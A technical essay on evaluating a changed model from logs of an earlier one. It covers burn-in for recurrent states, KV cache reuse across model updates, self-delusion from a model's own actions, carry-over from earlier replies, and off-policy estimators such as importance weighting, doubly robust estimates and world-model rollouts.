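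discrepancy = ‖Q(m̂) − Q(m)‖ / |max Q(m̂)|

The numerator is the size of the difference in Q-values across all actions. Dividing it by the largest Q-value in the sequence makes different games comparable. Both sets of Q-values are computed with the same weights, so the measure excludes the ordinary change in Q-values from learning.

On several tasks in a simulated 3D world, starting from zero gave the largest discrepancies, which shrank by the end of the sequence but stayed larger than with stored states. Adding a burn-in to the zero start improved the agents' scores and reduced the discrepancy where learning began, but not much at the end. Stored states brought larger and more consistent improvements. Combining stored states with a burn-in gave the smallest discrepancy at the end of the sequence and the most reliable gains in score. The resulting agent, R2D2, quadrupled the previous best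 result on 57 Atari games.

The scores are better evidence than the discrepancies, because the discrepancy measure is biased towards stored states. The state m also came from old weights, so a network that starts from a stored state matches m exactly at first. The ideal repair would be to recompute the state from the beginning of the game with the current network, but the measure would still show a discrepancy.

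A burn-in works well when the effect of the network's starting state fades quickly, and poorly when it lasts a long time. Suppose the state is one number, which the network multiplies by w at each step before adding something that depends on the input. Two starting states that differ by d then differ by wᵏ·d after k steps. With w = 0.9, only 1.5% of the initial error remains after 40 steps, but with w = 0.99, 67% remains. A burn-in also can't recover a preference that the user mentioned before it began, which may be why combining it with a stored state works best.

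### Stored calculations in language models

For each token they read, most language models calculate sets of numbers called keys and values, which they use to process later tokens. Software stores these in a KV cache to avoid recalculating them, so the past isn't compressed into one state. The cache depends on the weights, as a recurrent state does, but the log usually contains the full text, so an engineer can discard the cache and have the changed model read everything again. This amounts to a burn-in over the whole history.

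Developers disagree about whether rereading is necessary when they update a model's weights mid-answer during reinforcement learning. *PipelineRL* (2025) notes that recomputing the cache removes the risk but slows generation. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports no loss of accuracy from keeping the old cache. *Motif 3* (2026) also describes keeping the old cache, but discarding training data more than one update old.

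*Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a coding agent whose runs can last through several updates and whose model includes recurrent layers. Old attention caches and old recurrent states both shifted the model's next-token probabilities, so its developers discard both and have the model reread the history. *CacheReforge* (2026) looks for an option between keeping the old caches and rereading the whole history, because how much text a model must reread varies from one update to another.

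A new release usually changes a model more than one training step does. In *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026) gave updated models the caches of their predecessors. In the main test, a model has to find one value in a long list of records. The table shows accuracy on 192 questions per update, with about 32,000 tokens of records.

| Update | Earlier model, own cache | Updated model, own cache | Updated model, earlier model's cache |
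|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | 89.6% | 86.5% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Flash-1017 | 98.4% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash to Flash-0731 | 55.7% | 25.5% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B to Instruct-2507 | 0% | 55.2% | 13.0% |

The earlier Qwen model scored zero because it used up its eight-token limit writing out its reasoning. Its cache still contained usable information, but the updated model did much worse with that cache than with its own.

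An average score can hide both gains and losses. With the old cache, DeepSeek's Flash-0731 lost 13 of the 49 answers it had got right and corrected 24 it had got wrong. On two sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents, it started its answers 2.1 and 5.1 times as fast but scored 7 and 3 points lower.

A cache also contains more than facts. DeepSeek's base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, scored 0% with its own cache because it usually repeated the question. With the cache of the later Flash model and no change to its own weights, it scored 91% on lists of about 2,000 tokens. The cached text included the instruction to return only the value, so the cache seems to have carried some of Flash's interpretation of that instruction over to the base model.

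Written text survives a model update better than a cache does, because words don't depend on the weights. But two versions of a model may read the same words differently. In the third row of the table, both DeepSeek models had the same records and used their own caches, yet the earlier model found the right value more than twice as often as the later one. The records were artificial lists, but the result shows that a note the earlier model could use may be less useful to the later one.

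### When a model takes its own guess as evidence

A model can also misjudge why someone wrote a text. Suppose an assistant learned from emails by human secretaries who could see their clients' calendars. A secretary who proposed ten o'clock usually knew that ten was free. The assistant can't see the calendar, so when it proposes ten, it is guessing. When it later rereads its own email, it may conclude that the client is free at ten.

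In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this a self-delusion and explain it with two boxes. One box contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. In 100 such games, the expert opens box 1 about 50 times and finds the prize there each time.

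Now the model has to play. Copying the expert's choices, it opens each box half the time. Suppose it chooses box 1. If it treats this choice as if the expert had made it, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in 1 | chose 1) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

The model now assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, though the true probability is still 0.5. If it had chosen box 2, it would have assigned probability 1 to finding the prize there.

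Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which they write as do(a). Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the result. The two ways of updating a belief about θ are

as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The second line leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that someone who knew θ would have chosen a, because the model chose a without access to θ. In the product for a log, only the W factors, not the model's own π factors, therefore update its belief about the hidden fact. Its belief stays at 0.5 before it opens box 1.

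In the box game, a single look inside ends the delusion, but the delusion can grow when results are less informative. Ortega and colleagues describe five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine chooses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model starts with a 20% belief that any given machine is the best. Suppose it chooses machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its choice as evidence of which machine is best, machine 3 has a weight of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 and each of the others 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. Its belief in machine 3 rises to 33%, even though it lost. If it treats the choice as an intervention, the weights are 0.25 for machine 3 and 0.75 for each of the others, and its belief in machine 3 falls to about 8%.

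Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. When the model treated its choices as evidence, it settled on the best machine in one run, but in another it chose machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won only five times. When it treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines at first and mostly chose the best one by the end of all three runs. These six runs only illustrate the argument, which depends on the calculation.

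The problem arises only when a hidden fact influenced the recorded actions. If the model can see everything the expert saw, both updates give the same answer, and if it can infer a lot about the hidden fact from its observations, the difference is small. More data from the expert doesn't help, because the records correctly describe what happens when the *expert* acts.

To train a model to treat its actions as interventions, Ortega and colleagues let it choose its own action and then have an expert show what action they would have taken in the same position. This resembles DAgger, but the method needs the expert even if the model could predict them perfectly. With only a log, the method fails as soon as the model's choice differs from the recorded one. Switching to another log that begins with the model's choice doesn't help, because that log may come from a case with a different hidden fact.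 Ortega and colleagues left open how to learn from recorded demonstrations alone.

The earlier model chose the actions in the log, and it may have used information that the log omits. Its email proposing ten o'clock is evidence that ten is free if it had checked a calendar, but not if it guessed. The changed model can't tell from the email whether the earlier one had checked. Treating every recorded action as an intervention would therefore sometimes discard useful evidence.

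The hidden fact may also be about the model itself. According to an abstract on the site of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, when a model generates a series of actions, its implicit prediction of the policy behind them can act as a hidden cause.

### How earlier replies affect later ones

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such effects in real conversations. Its main tests resemble regeneration from recorded prefixes, because the models read recorded replies they had not written. In one conversation, the user first asked for code for UMAP, a method of plotting complex data, and later for code for a different method, t-SNE. With the earlier reply in the history, the model carried over a setting from UMAP and introduced a bug. Without that reply, it wrote correct code.

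A second model judged that 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%) contained carried-over material of this kind. Huang and colleagues took the 96 cases in the three most common categories, replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge found no carry-over in the new answers, which suggests that the content of the old replies matters more than the length of the history. But they chose only cases that had already shown carry-over, and they don't report how many would have shown it again with the original history. In one test, GPT-5.2 apologised for the unrelated text as if it were its own.

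Deleting a model's old replies helps on some tasks and hurts on others. When Li and colleagues replaced earlier replies with "Acknowledged.", the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose by 0.223 on tasks that involve calling software functions but fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, where the earlier code was probably useful. Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Filler of the same length as the original replies had almost the same average effect.

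Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the result. This probably overstates how often a single reply caused the bad result, because they tried about six replacements per conversation and results varied between runs. When they repeated 60 of the replacements with large effects, only 43 were classed the same way (better, worse or unchanged) all three times.

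Şenol (November 2026) made two comparisons in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*. In the first, users revealed 48 maths problems piece by piece over four to nine messages. Each model answered once with its own replies in the history and once with only the user's messages. GPT-4o-mini solved 33 problems with its replies and 43 without them. Mistral-7B solved 3 with and 17 without, and Llama-4 Scout solved 41 with and 46 without, although the last difference was not statistically significant.

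Removing the replies also shortened the history and moved the user's messages closer together, so Şenol does not attribute the whole difference to what the replies said. But the way Mistral-7B failed fits Ortega and colleagues' account. When the history included its earlier requests for more information, it tended to keep asking after the user had supplied the last piece. It may have treated its own requests as evidence that something was still missing, though Şenol did not test this explanation.

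The second comparison used conversations of 100 messages in which models had to keep track of something that changed, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. With the full history, the accuracy of three models fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. When the models instead received the latest message and a short summary of the current state, their accuracy after turn 20 was 65% to 71%. The summary helped, but it shortened the history, removed the old replies and corrected any earlier errors all at once, so the result doesn't show which of these changes mattered. The comparison also used fairly weak models, because the questions were too easy for a stronger one.

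As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, its repeated answers to the same question became slightly more alike in wording, and their similarity score rose from 0.94 to 0.98. An engineer who replays a long transcript to a changed model therefore can't assume that consistent answers are correct.

A separate program calculated the correct state for Şenol's summaries, and Şenol expects summaries that models write themselves to work less well. The email assistant writes its own overnight notes. If it wrongly wrote on Tuesday that the client had agreed to ten o'clock, the changed model would still read that error on Wednesday, even if an engineer had deleted the conversation.

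## Reweighting and filtering the log

A log of the earlier model's actions isn't a fair sample of what the changed model would do, but many entries record actions that either model might take, and the responses to those actions are still valid. An engineer can therefore keep only the entries that match what the changed model would do, or keep them all and give more weight to actions it is more likely to take than the earlier model was. Both methods estimate how the changed model would perform on average, not what would have happened on a particular day.

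### Keeping the events on which both policies agree

In 2009, Yahoo's front page highlighted one news story for each visitor, from a pool of about 20. As with advertisements, the log recorded only the response to the story shown. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) tested new selection policies by filtering the log of visits for which Yahoo had picked the story at random. The software has the new policy choose a story for each of these visits, and counts the visit toward the policy's click rate only if the choice matches the logged story.

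This estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many possible logs equals the true value. Let x be what the policy knows about a visitor, D(x) the probability that such a visitor arrives, and r the reward (1 for a click, 0 otherwise). If each of K stories had the same chance of appearing, the probability that a logged visit has a given x, a and r and passes the filter is

D(x) · (1/K) · π′(a | x) · P(r | x, a)

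The factor 1/K is the same for every visit, so it affects how many visits pass the filter but not the proportions of different kinds. The rest of the expression is the probability of x, a and r when the new policy chooses the stories.

If the earlier model didn't choose its actions with equal probability, the filter can give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose half of an email assistant's users are patient and half are hurried, and a clarifying question helps only the patient ones. A model that asks everyone would succeed half the time. But if the earlier model asked 80% of the patient users and 20% of the hurried ones, four in five logged questions went to patient users, and the filter's estimate of the success rate would be 80%. An engineer who knows these probabilities can correct the estimate by keeping all the questions to hurried users and only a quarter of those to patient users. In general,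 this method, called rejection sampling, keeps each event with probability π′(a | x) / (M · π(a | x)), where M is the largest value of π′/π.

Li and colleagues compared filtered click rates with live ones, using about 40 million random visits over ten days. For a policy that Yahoo was running at the same time, the two agreed closely, both for individual stories and for each day. They first had to count consecutive views of the same story as one visit, because visitors served by the live policy often saw a story several times, and the earlier views may have made them less likely to click on later ones. Visitors in the random group usually saw different stories.

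### Why long sequences rarely survive

With 20 stories, about 2 million of the 40 million visits pass the filter. A mismatch removes only one visit, because the next visitor arrives regardless. In a day of email, the record after a mismatch may no longer show what would have happened, so the changed model has to match the whole sequence. If the earlier model chose among K equally likely actions at each of T steps, the probability of a full match is K⁻ᵀ. Had the Yahoo visits come in linked sequences of five, each of the 8 million sequences would have had a one in 3.2 million chance of passing, and only two or three would have passed.

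Open-ended text makes matching harder still. A filter that compares text treats two emails that ask the same question in different words as different actions. An engineer can group emails by purpose, such as asking a question or making a guess, but then has to assume that differences in wording within a group don't affect the reply.

### Giving some events more weight

Instead of discarding events, an engineer can multiply each reward by the importance weight

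w = π′(a | h) / π(a | h)

and average the results. For a single decision, the average over the log is

∑ π(a | h) · [π′(a | h) / π(a | h)] · r(h, a) = ∑ π′(a | h) · r(h, a)

where the sums run over the possible actions and r(h, a) is the average reward for action a. The earlier model's probabilities cancel, which leaves the changed model's average reward. For a sequence, the weight is the probability of the whole log under the changed model divided by its probability under the earlier one. The world's factors W are the same in both and cancel too, so the weight is the product of the ratios for the model's own choices. The engineer doesn't need to know how clients answer emails.

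Suppose the earlier model chooses action A half the time and action B otherwise, while the changed model chooses A 90% of the time. Each A has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each B a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The average weight is 1, as it should be, but the average squared weight is

0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64

The mean squared weight determines how much the estimate varies from one log to another. A common rule of thumb divides the number of logged sequences by it to get the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of fresh sequences that would give an equally precise estimate. For one decision, the mean squared weight is 1.64, so 1,000 logged sequences have an effective sample size of about 610. For ten decisions, it is 1.64¹⁰, or about 141, and the effective sample size falls to about 7.

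Most of this loss comes from a few sequences. The changed model chooses A ten times in a row in 35% of its runs, but the earlier model does so in only one run in 1,024. Each such sequence in the log therefore gets a weight of 357. A log of 1,000 sequences has a 38% chance of containing none, and the estimate then includes no data on the changed model's most common sequence. The engineer may not notice, because the remaining weights look less extreme than they should.

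The email assistant's log is poor evidence about the changed model, even for single decisions. The earlier model asked 5% of the time and the changed model asks 90% of the time, so each logged question has a weight of 18. The mean squared weight is about 16, so 200 logged requests give about as much information as 12 fresh ones.

Large weights can also push the estimate outside the range of the recorded rewards. If 1,000 weights add up to 1,240 and every sequence earned a reward of 1, the ordinary estimate is 1.24. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by 1,000 gives 1. This self-normalised estimate always stays within the range, but it has a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows. *Contextual Bandit Applications in Customer Support Bot* (2021) describes a team that used the self-normalised estimate to decide which policies to try on real users. A new policy needed a higher estimated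 reward than the old one, and the estimate had to have low variance. The bot offered users a list of options, and the team could use only the cases where the old and new policies agreed on the option that the user clicked.

### Shortening the product

An early reward can't depend on later choices. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) analysed importance-weighted estimators, including one that weights each reward only by the ratios up to its own step. In the ten-step example, the effective sample size is then 610 for the first reward, 84 for the fifth and 7 for the tenth. These per-step weights add no bias, but the log has to show when each reward arrived. They don't help if the only reward comes at the end, such as whether the client got a meeting.

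Per-step weights can even increase the variance. Suppose every sequence earns 1 at the first step and loses 1 at the second. The total is always zero, and weighting the whole sequence keeps it at zero. With per-step weights, the gain and the loss get different weights and no longer cancel. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) gives two-step problems in which the variance increases even though no reward is negative, in one case from 0.12 to 0.24. The paper also proves that per-step weights can't increase the variance when sequences with large weights also tend to have large weighted rewards, which is plausible if the changed model has learned to choose better actions.

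Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, drop the product and instead weight each situation by how often the changed policy would visit it, relative to how often the earlier one did. Suppose that in the ten-step example, each choice affects only the next situation. The tenth reward then depends only on the ninth and tenth choices, so its mean squared weight is 1.64², or 2.69, and the effective sample size rises from 7 to 372.

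The gain depends on different histories leading to the same situation. But an email assistant reads its whole history, so almost every situation is unique, and the ratio of visits is the full product again. An engineer can group similar histories, but this introduces bias if the differences between them affect what happens next. The ratios must also be estimated from the log, and errors in those estimates add further bias.

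Weights on visited situations are unbiased when the ratios are exact, but Liu, Bacon and Brunskill found short problems in which these weights still have higher variance than per-step weights. For long sequences, they show that the variance of whole-sequence weights grows exponentially with length under fairly mild conditions. Per-step weights and weights on visited situations can reduce this to growth with the square of the length, but only in some problems.

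### Capping the weights

Capping the weights is a simple way to limit variance, but it makes the estimate less sensitive to the rare sequences that matter most. For example, capping the ten-step weights at 10 lowers the weight of every sequence with nine or ten A's. These sequences make up 74% of the changed model's runs but would receive only 29% of the total weight.

When a model learns with capped weights, it can end up estimating the value of a different policy. *IMPALA* (2018) describes a training system in which actors collect experience with a policy that may differ from the learner's current one. Its correction, V-trace, has two caps. One limits how strongly the difference between the predicted and observed reward at a step affects learning. The other limits how much later differences affect the estimates for earlier situations. The first cap, c, determines which policy the system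 evaluates. If the value estimates can be represented exactly, they settle on those of a policy that chooses actions in proportion to

min(c · π(a | h), π′(a | h))

With c = 1, the A-or-B example gives 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, so the system evaluates a policy that chooses A 83% of the time instead of 90%. For the email assistant, the values are 0.05 for asking and 0.10 for guessing, so the system evaluates a policy that asks a third of the time instead of the changed model's 90%. The bias is therefore small when the two models are similar and grows as they diverge.

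Another drawback of capping each factor separately is that a small ratio at one step can permanently reduce the weight of everything after it. If the ratios at two steps are 0.2 and 1.8, their product is 0.36, but capping each at 1 reduces it to 0.2. *Trajectory-Aware Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes capping the accumulated weight instead, at a threshold that falls over time, so the second ratio can partly offset the first. According to the paper, this should help most in tasks where a few critical actions largely determine the outcome.

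Language models produce especially long products because each token adds a factor. If the mean squared weight is only 1.01 per token, it reaches about 21,000 for a 1,000-token answer, and 1,000 weighted answers are then less useful than one fresh answer. Common training methods such as PPO and its variants therefore calculate a separate ratio for each token and limit how much each ratio can affect the update. These ratios correct for data that is an update or two old, and for small differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them. But each ratio covers only the choice of a token after the recorded prefix and leaves out how likely the model was to write that prefix. This omission matters little when the two versions of the model are nearly identical. When Sheng and colleagues replayed an entire training run, truncated weights delayed the collapse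 but didn't prevent it.

### Combining weights with a prediction

An engineer could instead fit a model that predicts the reward r̂(h, a) for every action, and average its predictions over the changed model's choices. This direct method has low variance because it has no weights, but any error in the predictions goes straight into the result. A doubly robust estimate uses the log to correct those errors:

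∑ π′(a′ | h) · r̂(h, a′) + w · (r − r̂(h, a))

The first term is the prediction for the changed model, summed over all actions a′. The second is the prediction's error on the logged action a, multiplied by that action's importance weight. The second term averages zero if the predictions are right and cancels the first term's error on average if the weights are right, so the estimate is unbiased in either case.

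In the earlier example, asking has a true value of 6 and guessing a true value of 5, so the changed model's true average is 5.9. If the reward model wrongly predicts 4 for asking, the direct method gives 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.1. Questions make up 5% of the log, each has a weight of 18, and the prediction for each is 2 too low, so the correction adds 0.05 × 18 × 2 = 1.8, which brings the estimate to the true average of 5.9.

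The weights now multiply the prediction errors instead of the full rewards, so good predictions reduce the variance, though bad ones can increase it. In 2012, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues compared these methods in *Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits*, using logs from a major website that chose which kind of content to show first for a search. The direct method gave a result about 21% higher than ordinary weighting. The doubly robust result was within 1% of ordinary weighting but hardly less variable, with a standard deviation of 0.026 compared with 0.027. Dudík and colleagues suggest that the predicted rewards were close to zero, so subtracting them changed little. For sequences, the same idea works with predictions of future reward at each step, but the correction still contains products of weights.

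Doubly robust estimates and self-normalised weights remain standard tools. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) uses both, and also warns that the measured advantage of a policy that adapts to each case depends heavily on whether the baseline is the best single action in hindsight or the single action that someone would have picked from the training data.

### Unknown probabilities and missing actions

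All these weights require the earlier model's probabilities. If engineers didn't log them, they can sometimes recompute them by running the earlier model again with its original sampling settings. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that engineers can also estimate them from the recorded choices. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) does this for a tutoring program, estimating how the difficulty of its exercises depended on a student's proficiency and on the round. Such an estimate can fail if the earlier policy used information that the log omits. If the email assistant proposed ten o'clock only after checking a calendar, and the log doesn't include the calendar, the estimated probability of proposing ten will be too low on days when ten was free and too high on other days.

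No weighting method can recover the results of an action that the earlier model never took. Suppose the changed model asks 60% of the time, guesses 10% of the time and passes the other 30% of requests to a colleague, which the earlier model never did. If asking is truly worth 6, guessing 5 and passing requests on 1, the changed model's average reward is 4.4. Ordinary weighting gives 4.1 because it counts passing requests on as worth 0. Self-normalised weighting leaves that action out and gives about 5.9. If a reward model assigns passing requests on the mistaken value of 7 used in the earlier example, the doubly robust estimate is 6.2.

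An engineer can at least detect this problem, because the average weight should be close to 1 and here it is about 0.7. A low average can also occur by chance when the log lacks a few rare sequences with large weights. In both cases the log doesn't cover what the changed model does. The engineer should check the average before normalising the weights, because normalising hides the shortfall.

The best time to address this is before recording the log. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies how to choose a logging policy that will make later estimates precise, including when the company doesn't yet know which policies it will want to test. It also analyses how much reward the logging policies earn, since trying less promising actions lowers it. If the earlier email assistant had asked 20% of the time instead of 5%, 200 vague requests would be worth about 49 fresh ones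 instead of 12, but its users would have had to answer 30 more questions.

### When the model under test is still learning

So far, the changed model has had a fixed policy. A company like Cursor, which retrains its coding model every few hours, might instead want to test a new learning rule before using it. The rule's first update changes what the model does next, which changes the data for the second update. Training on 70% of an old log and testing on the other 30% doesn't show how well the rule would work in use, because a model using the rule would have collected different data.

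Li and colleagues' filter can handle this for independent visits. The software adds a visit and its result to the learner's history only if the learner's choice matches the log. With random logging, this history has the same distribution as it would have had live. They tested the filter on three learning rules that Yahoo ran for between two and three weeks. Unlogged editorial rules sometimes forced particular stories onto the page, so live and filtered click rates weren't directly comparable. Li and colleagues therefore checked whether the ratio of filtered to live click rates varied from day to day in the same way for different rules. Between two simple rules, the relationship had a slope of 1.02, where 1 would mean equal treatment. Between a simple rule and a personalised one, it was 1.11. The filter seems good enough to detect large differences between learning rules but could misrank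 two that perform similarly.

A single run can also be misleading, however long it is. Li and colleagues give the example of a learner whose first visitor determines whether it always chooses the good action or always the bad one, with equal probability. Its average reward across runs is 0.5, but each run gives 0 or 1. An evaluator therefore needs several runs, each of which uses up more of the log.

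Dudík and colleagues got longer runs by accepting some bias. Rejection sampling has to lower every acceptance probability to accommodate the event with the largest ratio, but their evaluator lets the required probability exceed 1 for a small share q of events and accepts those. In one test, they turned a set of labelled news articles into a log and evaluated a classifier that retrained after every 15 examples, up to 300. They had all the labels, so they could calculate its true error rate.

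| Method | Typical error of the estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Direct method | 3.3 |
| Rejection sampling | 1.8 |
| New evaluator, q = 0 | 1.3 |
| New evaluator, q = 0.01 | 0.9 |
| New evaluator, q = 0.05 | 1.2 |
| New evaluator, q = 0.1 | 9.5 |

A little bias improved the estimate, but at q = 0.1 the estimate was much worse than the alternatives. Dudík and colleagues prove that the error in the total reward over T rounds is at most T(T + 1)/2 · ε/(1 − ε), where ε limits the bias introduced in one round. This bound is quadratic in T, like Ross and Bagnell's, and for a similar reason. A wrongly accepted event stays in the learner's history and affects its later choices. On the website's data, the evaluator with q = 0.1 added about 13,000 of 20,000 events to the history, while rejection sampling added about 900. But the policies in that test didn't learn, so the extra events carried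 less risk.

### Learning over several steps

In *Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2016), Mandel, Liu and colleagues extended the method to learners whose actions affect what they encounter next. One of their three evaluators, the queue method, sorts the logged steps into a pile for each combination of situation and action. When the learner takes an action, the software gives it the next unused outcome from the matching pile, and the test ends if that pile is empty. The queue method doesn't need the earlier model's probabilities, because the outcome of an action in a given situation doesn't depend on why it was taken.

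Per-state rejection sampling sorts the steps by situation alone and accepts or rejects each by comparing the two policies' probabilities. It uses more of the log when the learner's choices resemble the logged ones. Both methods assume that the situation includes everything relevant from the past. Per-episode rejection sampling doesn't need this assumption because it accepts or rejects whole episodes. After a rejection, the software resets the learner to its state before the episode. This would suit an episode such as a day of email, but the chance of acceptance falls quickly as episodes get longer.

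Each method guarantees that, given the learner's history so far, the next data it receives has the same distribution as in live use. Averages over many runs can still be biased, because some runs end sooner than others. Suppose the learner takes each of two paths half the time, but 99% of the log follows the second. Runs that take the first path soon run out of data, so the later averages come mostly from the second path. If that path gives higher rewards, the learner appears to improve more than it would in live use. Mandel and colleagues remove this bias for whole episodes by giving every episode the same overall chance of acceptance, but this variant usually accepted very few episodes.

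They tested the evaluators on data from 11,550 players of Treefrog Treasure, a game that teaches fractions. With four decisions per player and a learner that chose partly at random, per-episode sampling simulated an average of 261 players before the data ran out, and per-state sampling simulated 174. In a simulated river with six situations but 20 steps per episode, per-episode sampling did poorly and the other two evaluators did much better. On another small problem, a simulator fitted to the log greatly overestimated how fast the learner would improve. Per-state sampling was more accurate and stopped when it ran out of data.

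### Measuring how well and how long a simulation runs

In *Towards Data-Driven Offline Simulations for Online Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Frujeri and colleagues (2022) call this task offline learner simulation and propose two measures for it. Efficiency is the number of steps the simulation can run before it stops. Fidelity is how closely it reproduces the real learning process. In practice, they measure fidelity as the typical distance between the simulated and real learning curves, which show, for example, the learner's performance after each stage of training. The fidelity of two simulations can be compared only over the same number of steps. Matching curves don't prove that a simulation is faithful, because a learner could reach the same scores through different experiences.

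Per-state sampling fails if no two observations are identical, because each pile then contains a single step. Tang and colleagues trained a network to recognise when different observations come from the same underlying situation, and sorted the log by those situations instead. They tested this in a grid of 25 cells, where the learner saw a random position within its cell. The simulation ran for 17 rounds of training with an error of 0.17 when it was given the true cells, and for 16 rounds with an error of 0.20 when it used the trained network, even though the network distinguished only 20 situations. Three cruder simulations ran for 50 rounds, but with errors between 1.15 and 1.51.

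This result is promising, but it comes from a very small problem with a randomly collected log, and Tang and colleagues presented it at a workshop as a preliminary experiment. For an email assistant, the network would have to learn which differences between two conversations will never matter again, which is much harder than recognising a cell in a grid.

*Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning Evaluation Methodologies* (Sujit, Braga and colleagues, 2022) instead measures how a learner improves as it receives more of a fixed log. This shows how efficiently the learner uses data and how it copes when the data changes, but not what data it would have collected, so a method that learns very well from a supplied log might still explore badly on its own.

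### When other agents have changed too

Importance weights work only if the W factors cancel, which they don't if the world has changed as well as the model. This happens routinely when several models learn at once, because each is part of the others' world. Suppose the client also has an assistant, which used to accept 20% of proposed times and now accepts 60%. Each logged acceptance then needs an extra weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each logged refusal 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The mean square of these extra weights is 2. If such an exchange follows each of the ten choices between A and B, the mean squared weight of the whole sequence rises from 141 to about 144,000.

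*Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster et al., 2017) proposes two remedies for this problem. In the first, agents that learn values from single stored steps weight each step by how likely the other agents are to act the same way now, relative to when the step was recorded. Obsolete steps gradually lose influence, but this requires the other agents' old and current probabilities. A company that trains all the agents has these, but the email assistant's developers wouldn't have them for the client's assistant. The second remedy gives the network extra input about when each step was recorded, such as how far training had progressed. The network can then learn different values for different stages of the other agents' learning, instead of averaging over all of them.

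If people or outside systems have changed, the probabilities needed to calculate a weight are usually unknown. *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (2023) addresses the common case where there is plenty of old data but only a little from the current period. An engineer can use both in the doubly robust formula by fitting the reward predictions to the old data and calculating the correction from the new data alone. Outdated predictions then make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as the new data covers the actions that the changed model takes.

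## Reconstructing the inputs that were never recorded

Reweighting can't supply the results of an action that the earlier model never took. To find out those results without trying the action, an engineer has to predict the missing inputs. This is usually done with a world model, a program that learns from logs to predict the next input from the history and the latest action. The world model is an estimate of W, written Ŵ.

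### Predicting what follows the first difference

On Wednesday, the software replays Tuesday's log until the changed model outputs "What time on Thursday?" From that point, Ŵ supplies the inputs in place of the log, starting with a reply from the user such as "After lunch, if possible." The changed model acts on this reply, and Ŵ predicts the next input from a history that includes both the reply and the action. The simulated tools that Williams and colleagues built for coding agents work the same way.

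Each prediction becomes part of the history for the next one, so an error can affect every later prediction. If Ŵ wrongly predicts that the user will ask for ten o'clock, the changed model will propose ten to the client, and the rest of the rollout will describe a day that would not have happened. If 5% of predictions contain a consequential error, 64% of 20-step rollouts contain at least one. An engineer may overlook this when checking Ŵ against the log, because the usual check supplies the true history at every step, as an open-loop driving test does.

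Ŵ's predictions are also least reliable for users' answers to clarifying questions, which the engineer needs most. The earlier model rarely asked these questions, so Ŵ has few examples of the answers.

Keeping the parts of the log that are still valid reduces the number of predictions. The valid parts include everything before the first differing action and the text of the landlord's message. The client's reply can't be reused as an input, but we know from it that the client can come at three on Thursday and not at ten. If the changed model later proposes three o'clock, Ŵ should have the client accept. This is safe only if the client's availability doesn't depend on what the assistant did. A client who receives the proposal at noon instead of nine may have filled the three o'clock slot by then.

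### Inferring the circumstances of one day

A structural causal model turns this use of evidence into a procedure. It treats each input as the result of a fixed rule f and hidden circumstances uₜ that the model's actions can't affect:

xₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, uₜ)

In the email example, the circumstances include the client's calendar and the time the user has in mind. W is the probability that f produces xₜ for a randomly drawn uₜ. So W gives the share of clients who would accept ten o'clock, while f and u together determine whether this client would have accepted it on this Thursday.

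To reconstruct a recorded day, we first infer the likely values of u from the whole log, including the entries after the point where the changed model's actions first differ from the logged ones. We then replace π with π′ and run f forward with the inferred u, so that the changed model chooses the actions. The reconstruction is identical to the log up to the first differing action.

Averaging such reconstructions over many logged days gives the changed model's average performance, provided that the causal model is right. The reason is that the circumstances don't depend on the policy, so

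∑ P(day) · P(u | day) = P(u)

where the sum runs over all the days that the earlier model might have had. With a perfect model, one could equally well draw u at random and ignore the log. The log helps when realistic circumstances are hard to invent.

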